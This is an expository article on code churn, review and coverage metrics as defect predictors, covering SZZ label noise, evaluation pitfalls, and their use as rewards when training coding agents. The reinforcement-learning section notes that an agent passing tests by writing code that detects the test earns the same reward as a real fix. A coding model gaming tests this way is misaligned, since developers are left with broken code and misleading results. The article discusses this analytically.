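# Repository process metrics as predictors of defects and as training targets for coding models

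## What are repository process metrics, and how is their power to predict defects tested?

Repository process metrics measure how developers change, review and test a software project's code. The best known are code churn (the amount of code added, deleted or changed in a period), the number of review rounds a change goes through, and test coverage (the share of lines or branches that run during testing). Researchers have used these metrics for more than twenty years to predict which parts of a program contain defects. Companies put them on dashboards to judge how teams are doing, and AI developers now use some of them, especially test results, to train models that write code. Both uses rely on the prediction research. A manager who asks for less churn, or an engineer who rewards a model for more coverage, assumes that the metric tracks quality and will keep tracking it once developers or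 models have an incentive to change it.

### One change, from edit to merge

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every file and a record of every past change. Suppose a developer fixes a bug in a shop's checkout page by replacing one line of a 200-line file and adding four more. The developer saves the edit as a commit, a bundle of changes with an author, a date and a short message. Git, the program that manages most repositories, can produce a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Here the diff shows five lines added and one deleted, so the churn, which is the total of the two, is six lines. Relative churn divides that by a base such as file size, which gives 3%. The history also shows how many developers have changed the file, how long ago it was last edited, and how many commits this author has made before.

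The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it enters the project. A server runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code and check its answers. If 153 of the file's 204 lines run during the tests, line coverage is 75%. A colleague reads the diff and asks for a correction, and the developer revises the code, which completes one review cycle. The colleague approves, and the developer merges the change. The pull request records the cycles, the reviewers and the hours spent waiting.

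Product metrics can be computed from the current code alone. They include its length, how deeply its conditions nest, and how many separate paths run through it (cyclomatic complexity). Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020), in *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, collected both kinds of metric for 722,471 commits from 700 GitHub projects. The product metrics took 500 days of processor time, because a tool has to fetch and parse each version of each file. The process metrics were about ten times faster to collect, and the same method works for any programming language. The two kinds overlap somewhat. Coverage belongs with the process metrics because it describes testing, but measuring it requires the code as well as the tests. Majumder and colleagues also list the length of the file before the change among their 18 process metrics, though strictly it is a product metric.

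### Where the defect labels come from

Nobody writes down the moment at which a defect enters the code, so researchers reconstruct it backwards from the repair. Most datasets rely on SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), set out its three steps:

1. Search the commit messages for words such as "Fixed" or "Bug" and for bug numbers.
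2. Look up each number in the bug tracker, the project's list of reported problems, to confirm that the commit really repaired a bug.
3. Use the diff to find the lines that the repair changed, then trace each line back to the commit that last touched it. That commit gets the label "defect-inducing".

If someone later fixes a bug by changing one of the five new lines in the checkout file, SZZ will label the commit that added those lines as the one that introduced the bug.

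Some datasets have one row per commit, and others have one row per file in a given release. Many of the per-file datasets skip the third step and instead mark a file as defective if a bug fix touched it within six months of the release. Each row also contains the metrics. Kamei and colleagues computed 14 for each commit, covering how widely the change spreads, its size, its purpose, the history of the files and the experience of the author. Most are simple counts, but they measured spread partly by entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the modified lines that falls in file k. Entropy is zero for a change confined to one file and 1.46 for a change of 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files.

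Errors enter at every step, and the largest comes from the bug tracker, where people file many things as bugs that are not bugs. Herzig and colleagues checked 7,401 issues by hand in 2013 and found that one in three "defects" was not a defect, an error that wrongly marked 39% of files as defective, according to *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020). Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, checked 11,295 issues from 38 projects of the Apache Software Foundation and found that in the median project, 42.3% of the supposed bugs were something else, mostly requests for improvement. For every 100 real bug fixes, SZZ found about 87 and added about 81 commits that fixed no bug. The published version of the study, *Problems with SZZ and features* (2022), also reports that under the six-month rule, for each file that the data correctly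 mark as defective, they mark one clean file as defective and miss two defective ones. Part of the mislabelling of issues comes from differing definitions, since developers may call anything undesirable a bug, while researchers mean wrong behaviour at run time.

Tracing a bug back to its origin adds a separate error. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, searched 19.6 million commits for messages in which the person fixing a bug names the commit that introduced it, and tested SZZ on 1,115 of these fixes. The basic algorithm found 69% of the commits the developers named, but only 39% of the commits it reported were correct. A variant that keeps only the most recent candidate found 57%, and 66% of its reports were correct. A repeat with 1,258 fixes by Rosa and colleagues (2023), *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants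 through a developer-informed oracle*, gave similar results. These may well be the easy cases, since Herbold and colleagues found twenty fixes of the same kind in their own projects, and ten of them repaired bugs less than five days old. On the other hand, *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018), which first removed false bug reports by hand, judged 65% of a sample of 922 SZZ labels to be correct.

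Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, is one of several known causes of these mistakes. A refactoring touches many lines, so it is often the last change to a line that later needs repair. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) examined 384 commits that SZZ had flagged and that contained refactorings. The refactoring had triggered the later fix in 147 of them but not in the other 237. In 68 of those 237, the bug was older than the commit, so SZZ had flagged the wrong commit. In another 74, SZZ had flagged the right commit, but the bug was in other lines.

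Git offers four algorithms for comparing two versions of a file, and the choice can affect both churn, which is used to predict defects, and the SZZ results against which those predictions are tested. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, compared the default algorithm with a newer one. Switching changed the SZZ result for 6.0% to 13.3% of bug fixes, depending on the project, and the churn figure for 1.7% to 8.2% of commits.

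The standard method fails when a repair only adds code. If the developer had repaired the checkout page only by adding a check for an empty basket, there would be no altered line to trace. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 artificial project histories with known answers and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. Fourteen of the histories contain a bug whose fix only adds code, and no configuration reported any commit for these. Newer tools use a language model. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) reports precision 2.4% to 9.2% higher than earlier methods. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), a model reads the SZZ candidates and, if none fits, does a binary search of the file's history, which does not depend on deleted lines.

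Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels matter. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) recounts that one group found models considerably less accurate when 20% to 35% of the training labels were wrong, while others found little harm. Herbold and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained a model on SZZ labels, then scored it against both cleaned labels and SZZ labels. Against cleaned labels, the model could not have saved money on 46.3% of releases, whatever a defect costs, compared with inspecting everything or nothing. Against SZZ labels, the figure for the same model was 72.4%. Cleaning the training labels made no significant difference. Label noise therefore does most of its harm in scoring, and it probably does not affect all commits equally. A commit that touches many lines has more chances to be the last to have touched a line changed in a later fix,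 so false labels should fall more often on high-churn commits. This would make churn look like a better predictor than it is.

### Scoring a predictor

A model must be tested on data that was not used to fit it. Kamei and colleagues divided their commits at random into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Majumder and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they fitted models on older releases and tested them on the latest three. This is closer to real use, where only past data is available for fitting.

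Suppose a project has 1,000 files, 50 of them defective, and a predictor flags 100 files, 35 of which are defective. Recall is the share of defective files that the predictor flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are defective, here 35 of 100, or 35%. Neither number means much alone, since a predictor that flags every file has perfect recall but only 5% precision. Accuracy, the share of files classified correctly, is an even worse guide, since this predictor scores 92% and one that never flags anything would score 95%.

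Precision and recall also depend on the predictor's threshold for flagging an item. AUC (area under the curve) avoids this by measuring the chance that the predictor ranks a random defective item above a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the predictor in the example gives only two scores, flagged and unflagged, and a tie counts as half, its AUC is 0.82.

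A flagged file is seven times as likely to be defective as a file picked at random. But the tool's usefulness also depends on how long the flagged files are, because people inspect lines. Suppose the project has 100,000 lines and the flagged files hold 60% of them.

| | Files | Defective files | Lines | Lines read per defective file found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 35 | 60,000 | 1,714 |
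| Not flagged | 900 | 15 | 40,000 | 2,667 |

A reviewer who picked files at random until they had read 60,000 lines would expect to find about 30 of the 50 defective files. The predictor finds 35, so its advantage over random selection has shrunk from sevenfold to about a sixth more defective files. Recall, precision and AUC are unchanged because they don't account for file length.

Effort-aware evaluation accounts for code length by counting the defects found within a fixed budget, usually 20% of all lines. Kamei and colleagues' model did respectably by the usual measures, with an average recall of 64% and precision of 34% across eleven projects. But when they inspected commits in order of predicted risk until they had covered 20% of the modified lines, they found only 5% of the defect-inducing commits in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. A random order would find 20%.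 The commits ranked riskiest were so large that a handful used up the budget. A second model, which predicted defects per modified line, found 28% and 43% respectively within the same budget. To interpret a claim that a metric "predicts defects", a reader therefore needs to know whether the budget is in files or lines.

### File size, and the difference between a sign and a cause

File length matters beyond the inspection budget because it can be a confounder, a third factor that drives both the metric and the number of defects. A file of 2,000 lines has more room for faults than a file of 50. It also gets more edits, from more people, and gives reviewers more to comment on. Nearly every count taken from a repository rises with file size, as do defects, so a metric can predict defects without adding any information beyond the line count.

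The standard remedy is to include size in the statistical model alongside the metric and see what the metric still explains. *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan, 2018) shows that this easily goes wrong when metrics correlate strongly, as complexity and size do. A common test, the default for such models in the statistics language R, attributes as much explanatory power as it can to the first metric in the formula and only the remainder to the next. Whichever metric is listed first therefore looks important, so complexity can appear to matter even where a more careful analysis finds no link between it and bugs. The paper cites a survey in which 63% of defect studies from 2000 to 2011 took no precaution against correlated metrics. Dividing by size helps, as relative churn does and as Kamei and colleagues did for lines added and deleted.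 But how size is handled can still determine the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) points to a published defect-prediction finding that reverses when each unit is weighted by its size.

Jiarpakdee and colleagues also found that removing the correlated metrics reduced their models' performance by less than five percentage points. A model can predict about equally well with different sets of metrics, so good prediction does not show which metrics matter.

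A metric's power to predict defects also doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed the metric. For example, a tax module may need frequent edits because the government revises its rules every year. The revisions also confuse developers, who make mistakes, so churn predicts defects well there. A manager who caps the number of edits will lower churn but leave the confusing rules in place, and defects may even rise, because repairs are edits too. A reviewer with one free hour can still use the ranking to decide where to look, without knowing why churn predicts defects. But anyone who wants to reduce defects by changing the metric needs different evidence, ideally an experiment that changes it in some projects and not in others. Kamei, Majumder and Jiarpakdee and their colleagues all used records of past projects, which aren't enough on their own to show whether changing a metric would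 reduce defects.

### How reinforcement learning trains a coding agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) deliberately changes the metric many thousands of times. In RL, a model tries things and an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever earned a higher reward. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to finish a task, and its training repeats a short loop.

For each task in training, the agent receives material such as a bug report and a copy of the repository, and works until it submits a change. A program then turns the result into a number called the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if a set of tests passes and 0 if any test fails, but it could also be a coverage percentage or a prediction of whether a user would accept the change. In one common version, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm subtracts the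 average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The algorithm then changes the model's internal weights slightly, in proportion to these scores, making the steps in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable.

The adjustment depends only on the reward. If one attempt passed because the agent repaired the fault and another because it wrote code that detects the test, both score +0.75, and the algorithm makes both more likely.

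## How well do churn and change history predict defects?

Developers introduce defects by changing code, so the most heavily changed code is an obvious place to look for them. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (2000), Graves, Karr and colleagues tested this on a very large, long-lived system. The number of times developers had changed a module predicted its faults better than its length did. Their best model added up the contributions of all past changes and gave the most weight to large and recent ones. Later studies mostly agree that change history helps to predict defects, but they disagree about how much it helps and how far it outperforms metrics of the current code.

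### Relative churn in Windows Server 2003

Churn is known as a predictor of defects largely because of work at Microsoft. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball studied the 2,465 binaries (compiled programs and libraries) of Windows Server 2003, which were built from about 45 million lines of code. They measured how much each binary had changed between the original release and Service Pack 1, a large bundle of updates, and used this to predict the number of defects per thousand lines in the updated version.

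Nagappan and Ball mainly argue that churn means little unless it is compared with a base, such as the size of the file. If a developer changes 200 lines in a file of 10,000 lines and another 200 in a file of 400, absolute churn is the same in both, but relative churn is 2% in the first and 50% in the second. Nagappan and Ball computed eight such ratios. The table gives the rank correlation of each ratio with defects per thousand lines. The correlation would be 1 if the ratio and the defect density put the binaries in the same order, and 0 if they were unrelated.

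| Ratio | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Lines added or changed ÷ total lines | 0.88 |
| Files changed ÷ number of files | 0.87 |
| Lines deleted ÷ total lines | 0.80 |
| Weeks of editing ÷ number of files | 0.73 |
| Lines worked on ÷ weeks of editing | 0.37 |
| Number of changes ÷ files changed | 0.29 |
| Lines added or changed ÷ lines deleted | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on ÷ number of changes | 0.26 |

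Together the eight ratios accounted for 81% of the variation in defect density, while the absolute measures accounted for 5%. Nagappan and Ball fitted the model on two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict defect density in the remaining third. The predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.93, and three more random splits gave correlations between 0.89 and 0.93.

Absolute churn probably did so badly because it was used to predict defects per thousand lines. Changed lines and defects both rise with code size, but dividing defects by size removes that effect, leaving little for a measure that mostly reflects size to predict. Absolute churn might predict the number of defects much better, but Nagappan and Ball did not test this.

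The same division inflates the correlation between relative churn and defect density. If each of the two files in the example has exactly one defect, the small file has 25 times the relative churn and 25 times the defect density of the large one, although the two differ only in length. The table fits this explanation fairly well. The four ratios that divide by the size of the binary, in lines or in files, all correlate at 0.73 or more, while the other four correlate at 0.37 or less. The share of code changed may still be what matters, but testing this would require predicting the number of defects with churn and size as separate variables.

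The study's best-known result is that churn separates fault-prone binaries from the rest with 89% accuracy (2,195 of 2,465). Nagappan and Ball called a binary fault-prone unless its defect density fell below the lower confidence limit of the average. Their classifier did about as well (90%) on binaries held back from the fitting. But they don't report how many binaries were fault-prone, so the 89% is weak evidence of how much churn improves on guessing. The correlations are better evidence, though they come from one update to one product, and that update contained relatively few new features.

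### Process metrics against product metrics

By the end of the 2000s, researchers had proposed dozens of defect predictors, but most had tested theirs on their own data, often from companies that would not release it. D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes, in *Evaluating Defect Prediction Approaches*, built a public benchmark to compare 25 predictors on the same data. It covers five open-source Java systems with 5,885 classes (a class is the basic unit of a Java program, usually one to a file). They computed each metric from data up to a release and predicted which classes would have defects reported in the following six months.

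The process metrics included the number of revisions, authors and past bug fixes, the lines added and removed, and the age of the file. Their median AUC was 0.891, compared with 0.875 for a set of 17 product metrics. This difference was significant in one statistical test, but that test pooled 500 results that all came from reshuffling the same five systems. A stricter test, which compared how the predictors ranked on each system, separated only the very best from the very worst. Which set predicted better also varied by system. On Equinox, a framework for running Java modules, the product metrics scored 0.920 and the process metrics 0.876, whereas on the search library Lucene the product metrics scored 0.764 and the process metrics 0.881.

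Single metrics predicted defects less well than sets of metrics. Across systems, the number of revisions alone had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85, and the number of lines alone ranged from 0.64 to 0.90. D'Ambros and colleagues also tested a hybrid that tracks how much a class's product metrics change every two weeks. Its AUC of 0.883 nearly matched that of the ordinary process metrics.

Their example from Eclipse, a programming tool, shows how much a predictor's apparent value depends on whether inspection effort is counted in classes or lines of code. When they ranked classes by past bug fixes, the top 20% of classes contained roughly 75% of the defects. When they ranked classes with effort measured in lines, the first 20% of the code contained only about 35%. Process metrics still scored slightly higher than product metrics once effort was taken into account, at 0.816 against 0.791 on a scale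 where 1 is the best possible order.

Rahman and Devanbu (2013), in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better*, found a larger gap and offered an explanation for it. They used 85 releases of 12 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, fitting a model on each release and testing it on the next. Models built on 54 product metrics had an AUC of about 0.8. Models built on process metrics did significantly better with all four learning methods they tried, and adding file size or the product metrics did not improve them further. When only 20% of the lines could be inspected, the product-metric models did little better than inspecting code in random order.

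This is because product metrics barely change between releases, with a rank correlation of around 0.96 between their values in one release and the next. A 3,000-line parser will still be one of the longest and most complex files in the next release, whether or not anyone has worked on it. Defects, however, appear in different files as developers turn to different parts of the system. A model built on product metrics therefore gives each file almost the same risk score in each release and keeps flagging the same files. Some of these files are repeatedly defective, but Rahman and Devanbu found that such files are larger and have fewer defects per line than files that have only just become defective, which makes them a poor use of a reviewer's time.

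Five of the 14 process metrics were almost as static as the product metrics, with correlations above 0.93: the experience of the file's main author, the experience of everyone who had changed it, the main author's share of the lines, the number of minor contributors, and the number of developers who had ever worked on it. The other nine, such as recent commits and lines added, had correlations below 0.32. Models built on the five static metrics reached an AUC of barely 0.8, about the same as the product metrics, while models built on groups of five changing metrics exceeded 0.9. This suggests that process metrics predict defects better than product metrics only when they reflect recent activity.

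The same pattern may instead result from how the metrics and defects were measured. Rahman and Devanbu computed most of their process metrics over the period of a release, and they counted a file as defective if someone fixed a defect in it during a release. From their description, the two periods appear to be the same. If so, every defective file has at least one commit in the period, because the fix is itself a commit, and a file that nobody changed cannot count as defective. Counts of recent activity would then include some of the fixes they are supposed to predict, while measures of ownership and experience would benefit much less from the overlap. D'Ambros and colleagues kept the two periods separate and found a gap of under 0.02.

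### The gap in 700 projects

The largest comparison, by Majumder and colleagues, found by far the widest gap. Across their 700 Java projects, the best process models had a median AUC of 95% and a recall of 98%, compared with 54% and 44% for the best product models. The best results came from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Product metrics missed 48% of the defects that process metrics found, and fewer than 1% of defects were found only with product metrics.

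| Study | Projects | AUC, process metrics | AUC, product metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| D’Ambros and colleagues | 5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Rahman and Devanbu | 12 | over 0.9 for recent activity, about 0.8 for ownership and experience | about 0.8 |
| Majumder and colleagues | 700 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The product models scored 0.8 or more elsewhere but little better than guessing here, and that drop needs explaining. The process models did not do much better here than in the earlier studies.

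The labels are the most likely cause. For each file that Majumder and colleagues labelled defective with SZZ, they also included the repaired version, labelled clean. Suppose a developer repairs a 500-line file by correcting one line. The file's length, nesting and complexity stay the same, so a model trained on product metrics gets two nearly identical rows with opposite labels, and no method can learn to tell them apart. The process metrics do differ between the two rows. By the time of the repair, the file has been through more changes, perhaps by more people, and the repair itself may be smaller than the commit that introduced the defect.

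A model that does well on such pairs has learned to distinguish the commit that broke a file from the commit that fixed it. A team deciding what to review needs to know which files are more likely to be defective than others. Length and complexity can help with that even if they are useless for the pairs. Majumder and colleagues do not list this mismatch among the threats to their study's validity.

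The validation method could also have widened the gap. The main test split the rows at random, so versions of one file could land in both the training and the test data. Some process metrics, such as the author's experience, also have the same value for every file in a commit. A flexible model could learn to identify a commit from these values and reproduce its label. However, the stricter test on later releases gave very similar results, so the random split is unlikely to be the main cause.

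Even the stricter test uses some information from the future. Majumder and colleagues ran SZZ over each project's whole history, so the training data for an old release can include defects that nobody had discovered when that release came out. Research reviewed in *CodeFlowLM* (Monteiro, Cabral and Oliveira, 2025) has found that defects take anywhere from days to more than 11 years to discover, and that ignoring this delay makes predictors look better than they are.

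Mislabelled bug reports may make churn in particular look more predictive than it is. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig and colleagues, 2013) describes false bug reports that had led to new features, updated documentation or internal refactoring. Developers do this kind of work mostly in files under active development, which already have high churn, so a model can score well on "defects" by predicting where developers will keep working. Majumder and colleagues were exposed to this problem because they identified repairs by searching commit messages for words as general as "issue", "error" and "problem". The bias of SZZ towards large commits would also favour churn.

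Majumder and colleagues found no significant difference between process and product metrics on one measure, the share of defects found within the first 20% of the lines. This is weaker evidence of a tie than it seems, because the measure sorts files by length within the flagged and unflagged groups, so length decides much of the order whatever the model predicts. Still, the measure is closer to what a reviewer with limited time would experience than an AUC of 95% is.

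Process metrics probably predict defects somewhat better than product metrics. The benchmark and the Apache study suggest an advantage of 0.02 to 0.1 in AUC, though the upper end may partly reflect leakage from the repairs. A gap of 0.41 seems to result from how the data were built.

### Predicting defects commit by commit

Kamei and colleagues predicted defects for individual commits because a warning about a whole file leaves a developer with a lot to read and may arrive a year after the mistake. A commit is small and has one author, who still remembers the reasons for it when the warning arrives. The study covered more than 250,000 commits from six open-source and five commercial projects.

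Kamei and colleagues calculated how their model would perform in daily use. The open-source projects averaged 9.4 commits a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model would flag 3.4 commits a day, of which 1.3 would actually introduce defects. Developers would therefore check 2.1 clean commits a day and miss 0.6 defective ones, which is tolerable if each check takes minutes. Precision is lower where defects are rare. In the fifth commercial project, a telephone switching system, only 2.5% of commits introduced defects, and precision was very low, although the model beat random selection.

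Newer predictors use the text of the change itself. A language model given the diff and commit message can in principle detect a missing check that no line count would reveal. In their review, Monteiro and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which small open models fine-tuned on labelled commits clearly outperformed large closed models that were only prompted. The best results came from giving the small models both the text and hand-built metrics like those Kamei and colleagues introduced. Several other studies in the review also support combining the two, including one in which a model using the code and a model using the metrics made different mistakes and worked better together. Change history therefore seems to contain information that the text of a change lacks, such as how often others have edited the file.

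A model fitted once becomes less accurate as the team and the code change, so in *CodeFlowLM*, Monteiro and colleagues kept fine-tuning theirs as new labels arrived. They compared it with a method that periodically refits a model on the metrics alone, and scored both by the geometric mean of the share of defective commits caught and the share of clean commits correctly passed. The fine-tuned model scored 10% to 68% higher on most projects.

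They also asked large models, including GPT-5, to point to the defective lines within a commit. GPT-5 did about as well as specialised models at finding defects in the first 20% of the lines, but the specialised models were better at putting a defective line at the top of the list. Monteiro and colleagues checked false alarms by hand and found that the large models were over-cautious and often needed context that was not in the diff. In some cases the model was possibly right and the label wrong, even though the dataset's creators had labelled the data by hand, line by line. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so the ranking of large and small models may be out of date. Doubtful labels will be a problem for any model, because they limit how much improvement anyone can measure.

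### What happened when developers saw the predictions

All of these results come from past data. When Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed a bug-prediction algorithm across Google, they found no identifiable change in how developers behaved (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013).

The algorithm scored files by their past bug fixes and gave recent fixes more weight. Its predictions do not seem to have been the problem. Boyter (2015) published a comment by one of the researchers, who recalls that the method behind the algorithm "did pretty well" when developers judged whether it had found bad code. A more plausible reason is that the warnings didn't tell developers what to do. People who work on a file every week usually know that it is troublesome, and a warning doesn't show them which line to fix. Because the score depended on past fixes, a careful change to a file would also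 get the same warning as a careless one. A commit-level predictor avoids some of these problems because it warns about code the developer has just written and can still revise.

In the trial, a good ranking failed to change developers' behaviour, so we can't tell how following it would have affected defects. The researcher Boyter quotes concluded that prediction would be most useful inside automated tools, for instance to run the tests that are most likely to fail before the others. Nobody has to be persuaded to act on the predictions in that case, and a wrong one wastes only a little computing time.

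Meta's Diff Risk Score uses a fine-tuned language model to estimate the chance that a proposed change will cause an incident in production. This lets the company allow low-risk changes during sensitive periods, when it used to block nearly all changes. This use requires a more reliable predictor than ordering tests does, because a missed defect can reach users.

### Which history metrics hold up?

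The most consistent finding is that large, spread-out and recent changes are risky. Relative churn was associated with defects in Windows. In the commit data of Kamei and colleagues, relative churn and the number of files a commit touched both raised the risk of defects in open-source and commercial projects. In most of the open-source projects, commits that fixed a bug were more likely than other commits to introduce a new one.

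These results hold for risk per commit or per file, but the pattern can reverse for risk per line. When Kamei and colleagues predicted defects per modified line in the commercial projects, they found that commits touching many files were less risky. A big commit is more likely to contain a defect, but each line in it may be safer than a line in a small commit.

Churn also improves predictions less when a model already has other information. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) added the number of modified lines to models that already used product metrics. The improvement was statistically significant but small (effect size 0.06). The metric they recommended was the number of distinct people who had changed the code.

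That recommendation does not generalize well, however. Kamei and colleagues found that having more previous developers raised the risk in three of the five commercial projects and lowered it in two of the six open-source ones. Among the earlier studies they review, one of Windows Vista and Windows 7 found more failures in binaries that more developers had worked on, while one of four open-source projects found that defective code was less likely to have several authors. Kamei and colleagues suggest that ownership explains the difference. Companies often assign code to a particular developer, so many contributors means that many outsiders have edited it. In an open-source project, it may mean that many people have reviewed and corrected the code.

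Developer experience is an even less dependable predictor. A higher number of earlier commits by the author was associated with a lower risk of defects in three open-source projects, but a higher risk in two others and in one commercial project. Experienced developers would probably make fewer mistakes than beginners on the same task, but they get different tasks. If a team gives them its hardest code, their commits will contain more defects than a beginner's, and a model will associate experience with higher risk. Giving that code to beginners instead would presumably lead to more defects.

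The time since a file's last change has a similar problem. In all six open-source projects, a commit was riskier if developers had changed the same files recently, but in two of the five commercial projects it was riskier if the files had been left alone for longer. Differences in what the projects count as a defect may partly explain this. The commercial projects mostly recorded defects that customers reported after a release. Companies often stop most changes for a while before a release, so the commits that caused those defects would date from the main period of development, well before the release. Open-source projects also record bugs that developers find in each other's recent work.

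Rankings of individual metrics are the least reliable findings. Majumder and colleagues ranked the process metrics by their importance to a random forest, once using all 700 projects and once using five projects picked at random. The two rankings had little in common. Across all 700, the most important metric was an obscure one, the average number of developers active on the files that people tend to commit with a given file. The way they paired broken and repaired files may also have affected this ranking. Correlated metrics make rankings less stable, since small differences in the data determine which of them ranks higher. A claim that one metric is the best predictor is therefore weak evidence about other projects if it is based on only a handful.

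## Do review cycles and reviewer participation predict defects?

Reviewing code finds defects. In a 1976 study at IBM, Fagan reported that formal inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests found eight. Whether review records predict which code will fail later is less clear. "Review metrics" can mean the share of changes that anyone reviewed, the number of reviewers, the amount of discussion, the number of review cycles, the time to approval, or the reviewers' expertise. These can diverge, since a change may wait two weeks for approval and get no comments, or go through four cycles in an afternoon. Evidence that one of them predicts defects is therefore only weak evidence that the others do.

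### The share of changes reviewed

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined two releases of Qt, an application framework, and one release each of VTK and ITK, two toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of files), they counted the defects fixed in the six months after the release. They then fitted a linear regression to these counts, using the share of each component's changes that had been reviewed, along with size, complexity, churn, earlier defects, how widely the changes were spread, and several measures of authorship.

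A larger share of reviewed changes was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but including this share improved the model significantly only in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The regression predicted at least one defect in a typical Qt 5.0.0 component if less than 60% of its changes had been reviewed, and at least two if less than 6% had. These figures overstate the predictions because McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive prediction up, counting a predicted 0.1 defects as one.

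The paper's raw counts also support a simpler comparison between components whose changes were all reviewed and components with some unreviewed changes.

| Release | Defective, all changes reviewed | Defective, some changes not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
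| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In Qt 5.1.0, components with unreviewed changes were three times as likely to be defective as components without them, but the proportion of changes reviewed was not a significant predictor in the regression for that release. The other variables already accounted for the difference, especially the number of minor authors (people who had made less than 5% of a component's changes). In ITK, components with unreviewed changes were less likely to be defective before adjusting for other variables, although the numbers are small.

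In Qt 5.0.0, nine components for communicating over serial ports had many defects, and at most 10% of their changes had been reviewed. Developers had started this code before Qt adopted its review tool, and had added many of the basic features in an incubation area with lax rules. New, experimental code like this would probably have had more defects than average even with careful reviews.

A low share of reviewed changes is thus a plausible warning sign in a project where many changes skip review. The measure is of little use where review is compulsory, because nearly every component then has the same value. In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the defective components had all their changes reviewed.

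### Discussion, haste and self-approval

McIntosh and colleagues then asked whether review quality affected defects. They kept only the components in which every change had been reviewed, which left too few in VTK to analyse. For each component they computed the share of changes that only their own author had approved, the share that no other team member had commented on, and the share approved faster than a reviewer could read them at 200 lines an hour.

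Components with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more defects, and this association was significant in all three remaining releases. Self-approval was significant only in Qt 5.0.0 and haste only in Qt 5.1.0. Self-approval had the largest effect. The regression predicted five defects, again rounded up, in an otherwise typical Qt 5.0.0 component where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. Only about one component in twenty had a share that high.

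These variables still contributed less than the older ones. McIntosh and colleagues removed each variable in turn and measured how much the model's AIC, a score of fit that penalises extra variables, worsened. In Qt 5.0.0, removing earlier defects worsened AIC by 68 points, compared with 24 for minor authors, 11 for self-approval and 4 for changes without discussion. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2016), an extended version of the study, added reviewer expertise and reported a significant link with quality for all three aspects of review.

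### A replication that found almost nothing

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the extended study with the original Qt data and then applied the same method to six releases of Google Chrome. They found that the review measures hardly improved the model. For Qt 5.0, the model accounted for 62% of the variation in defects with these measures and 61% without them. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%, and the differences for Chrome were similarly small.

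Krutauz and colleagues could not reproduce the original models either, even with the same data and steps. Their model for Qt 5.1 accounted for 66% of the variation, while the original accounted for 46%. The models differed because the two teams chose differently among correlated variables. For Qt 5.0, the original team had dropped the number of earlier defects as redundant, whereas Krutauz and colleagues kept it and dropped other variables. The significance of review measures also varied between releases. For example, the typical length of discussion was influential in Qt but insignificant in Chrome. When Krutauz and colleagues discussed the results with McIntosh, he said he did not believe that review measures could dominate the traditional ones.

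To avoid choosing variables by hand, they also fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows connect variables that depend on each other. An algorithm searches for the arrows that best fit the data. Once the values of a variable's closest neighbours are known, the other variables add no information about it. In the network for all releases of Qt and Chrome combined, only earlier defects, size and minor authors were direct neighbours of post-release defects.

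In the network, having five or more reviewers raised a directory's estimated chance of a post-release defect from 20% to 33%. This connection runs entirely through authorship, because directories that many people edit, some only occasionally, have both more reviewers and more defects. In a table of correlations, reviewers would look harmful.

This does not prove that reviewing has no effect, and Krutauz and colleagues say they did not try to establish causes. Some arrows in their model point backwards in time, from review measures to defects that developers had already fixed. They suggest reversing these arrows, because a troubled module probably attracts more scrutiny. Holding earlier defects constant may also hide part of the effect of reviews. If careless reviews let in bugs that developers find before the release, the model counts those bugs as earlier defects and attributes the harm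 to them rather than to the reviews.

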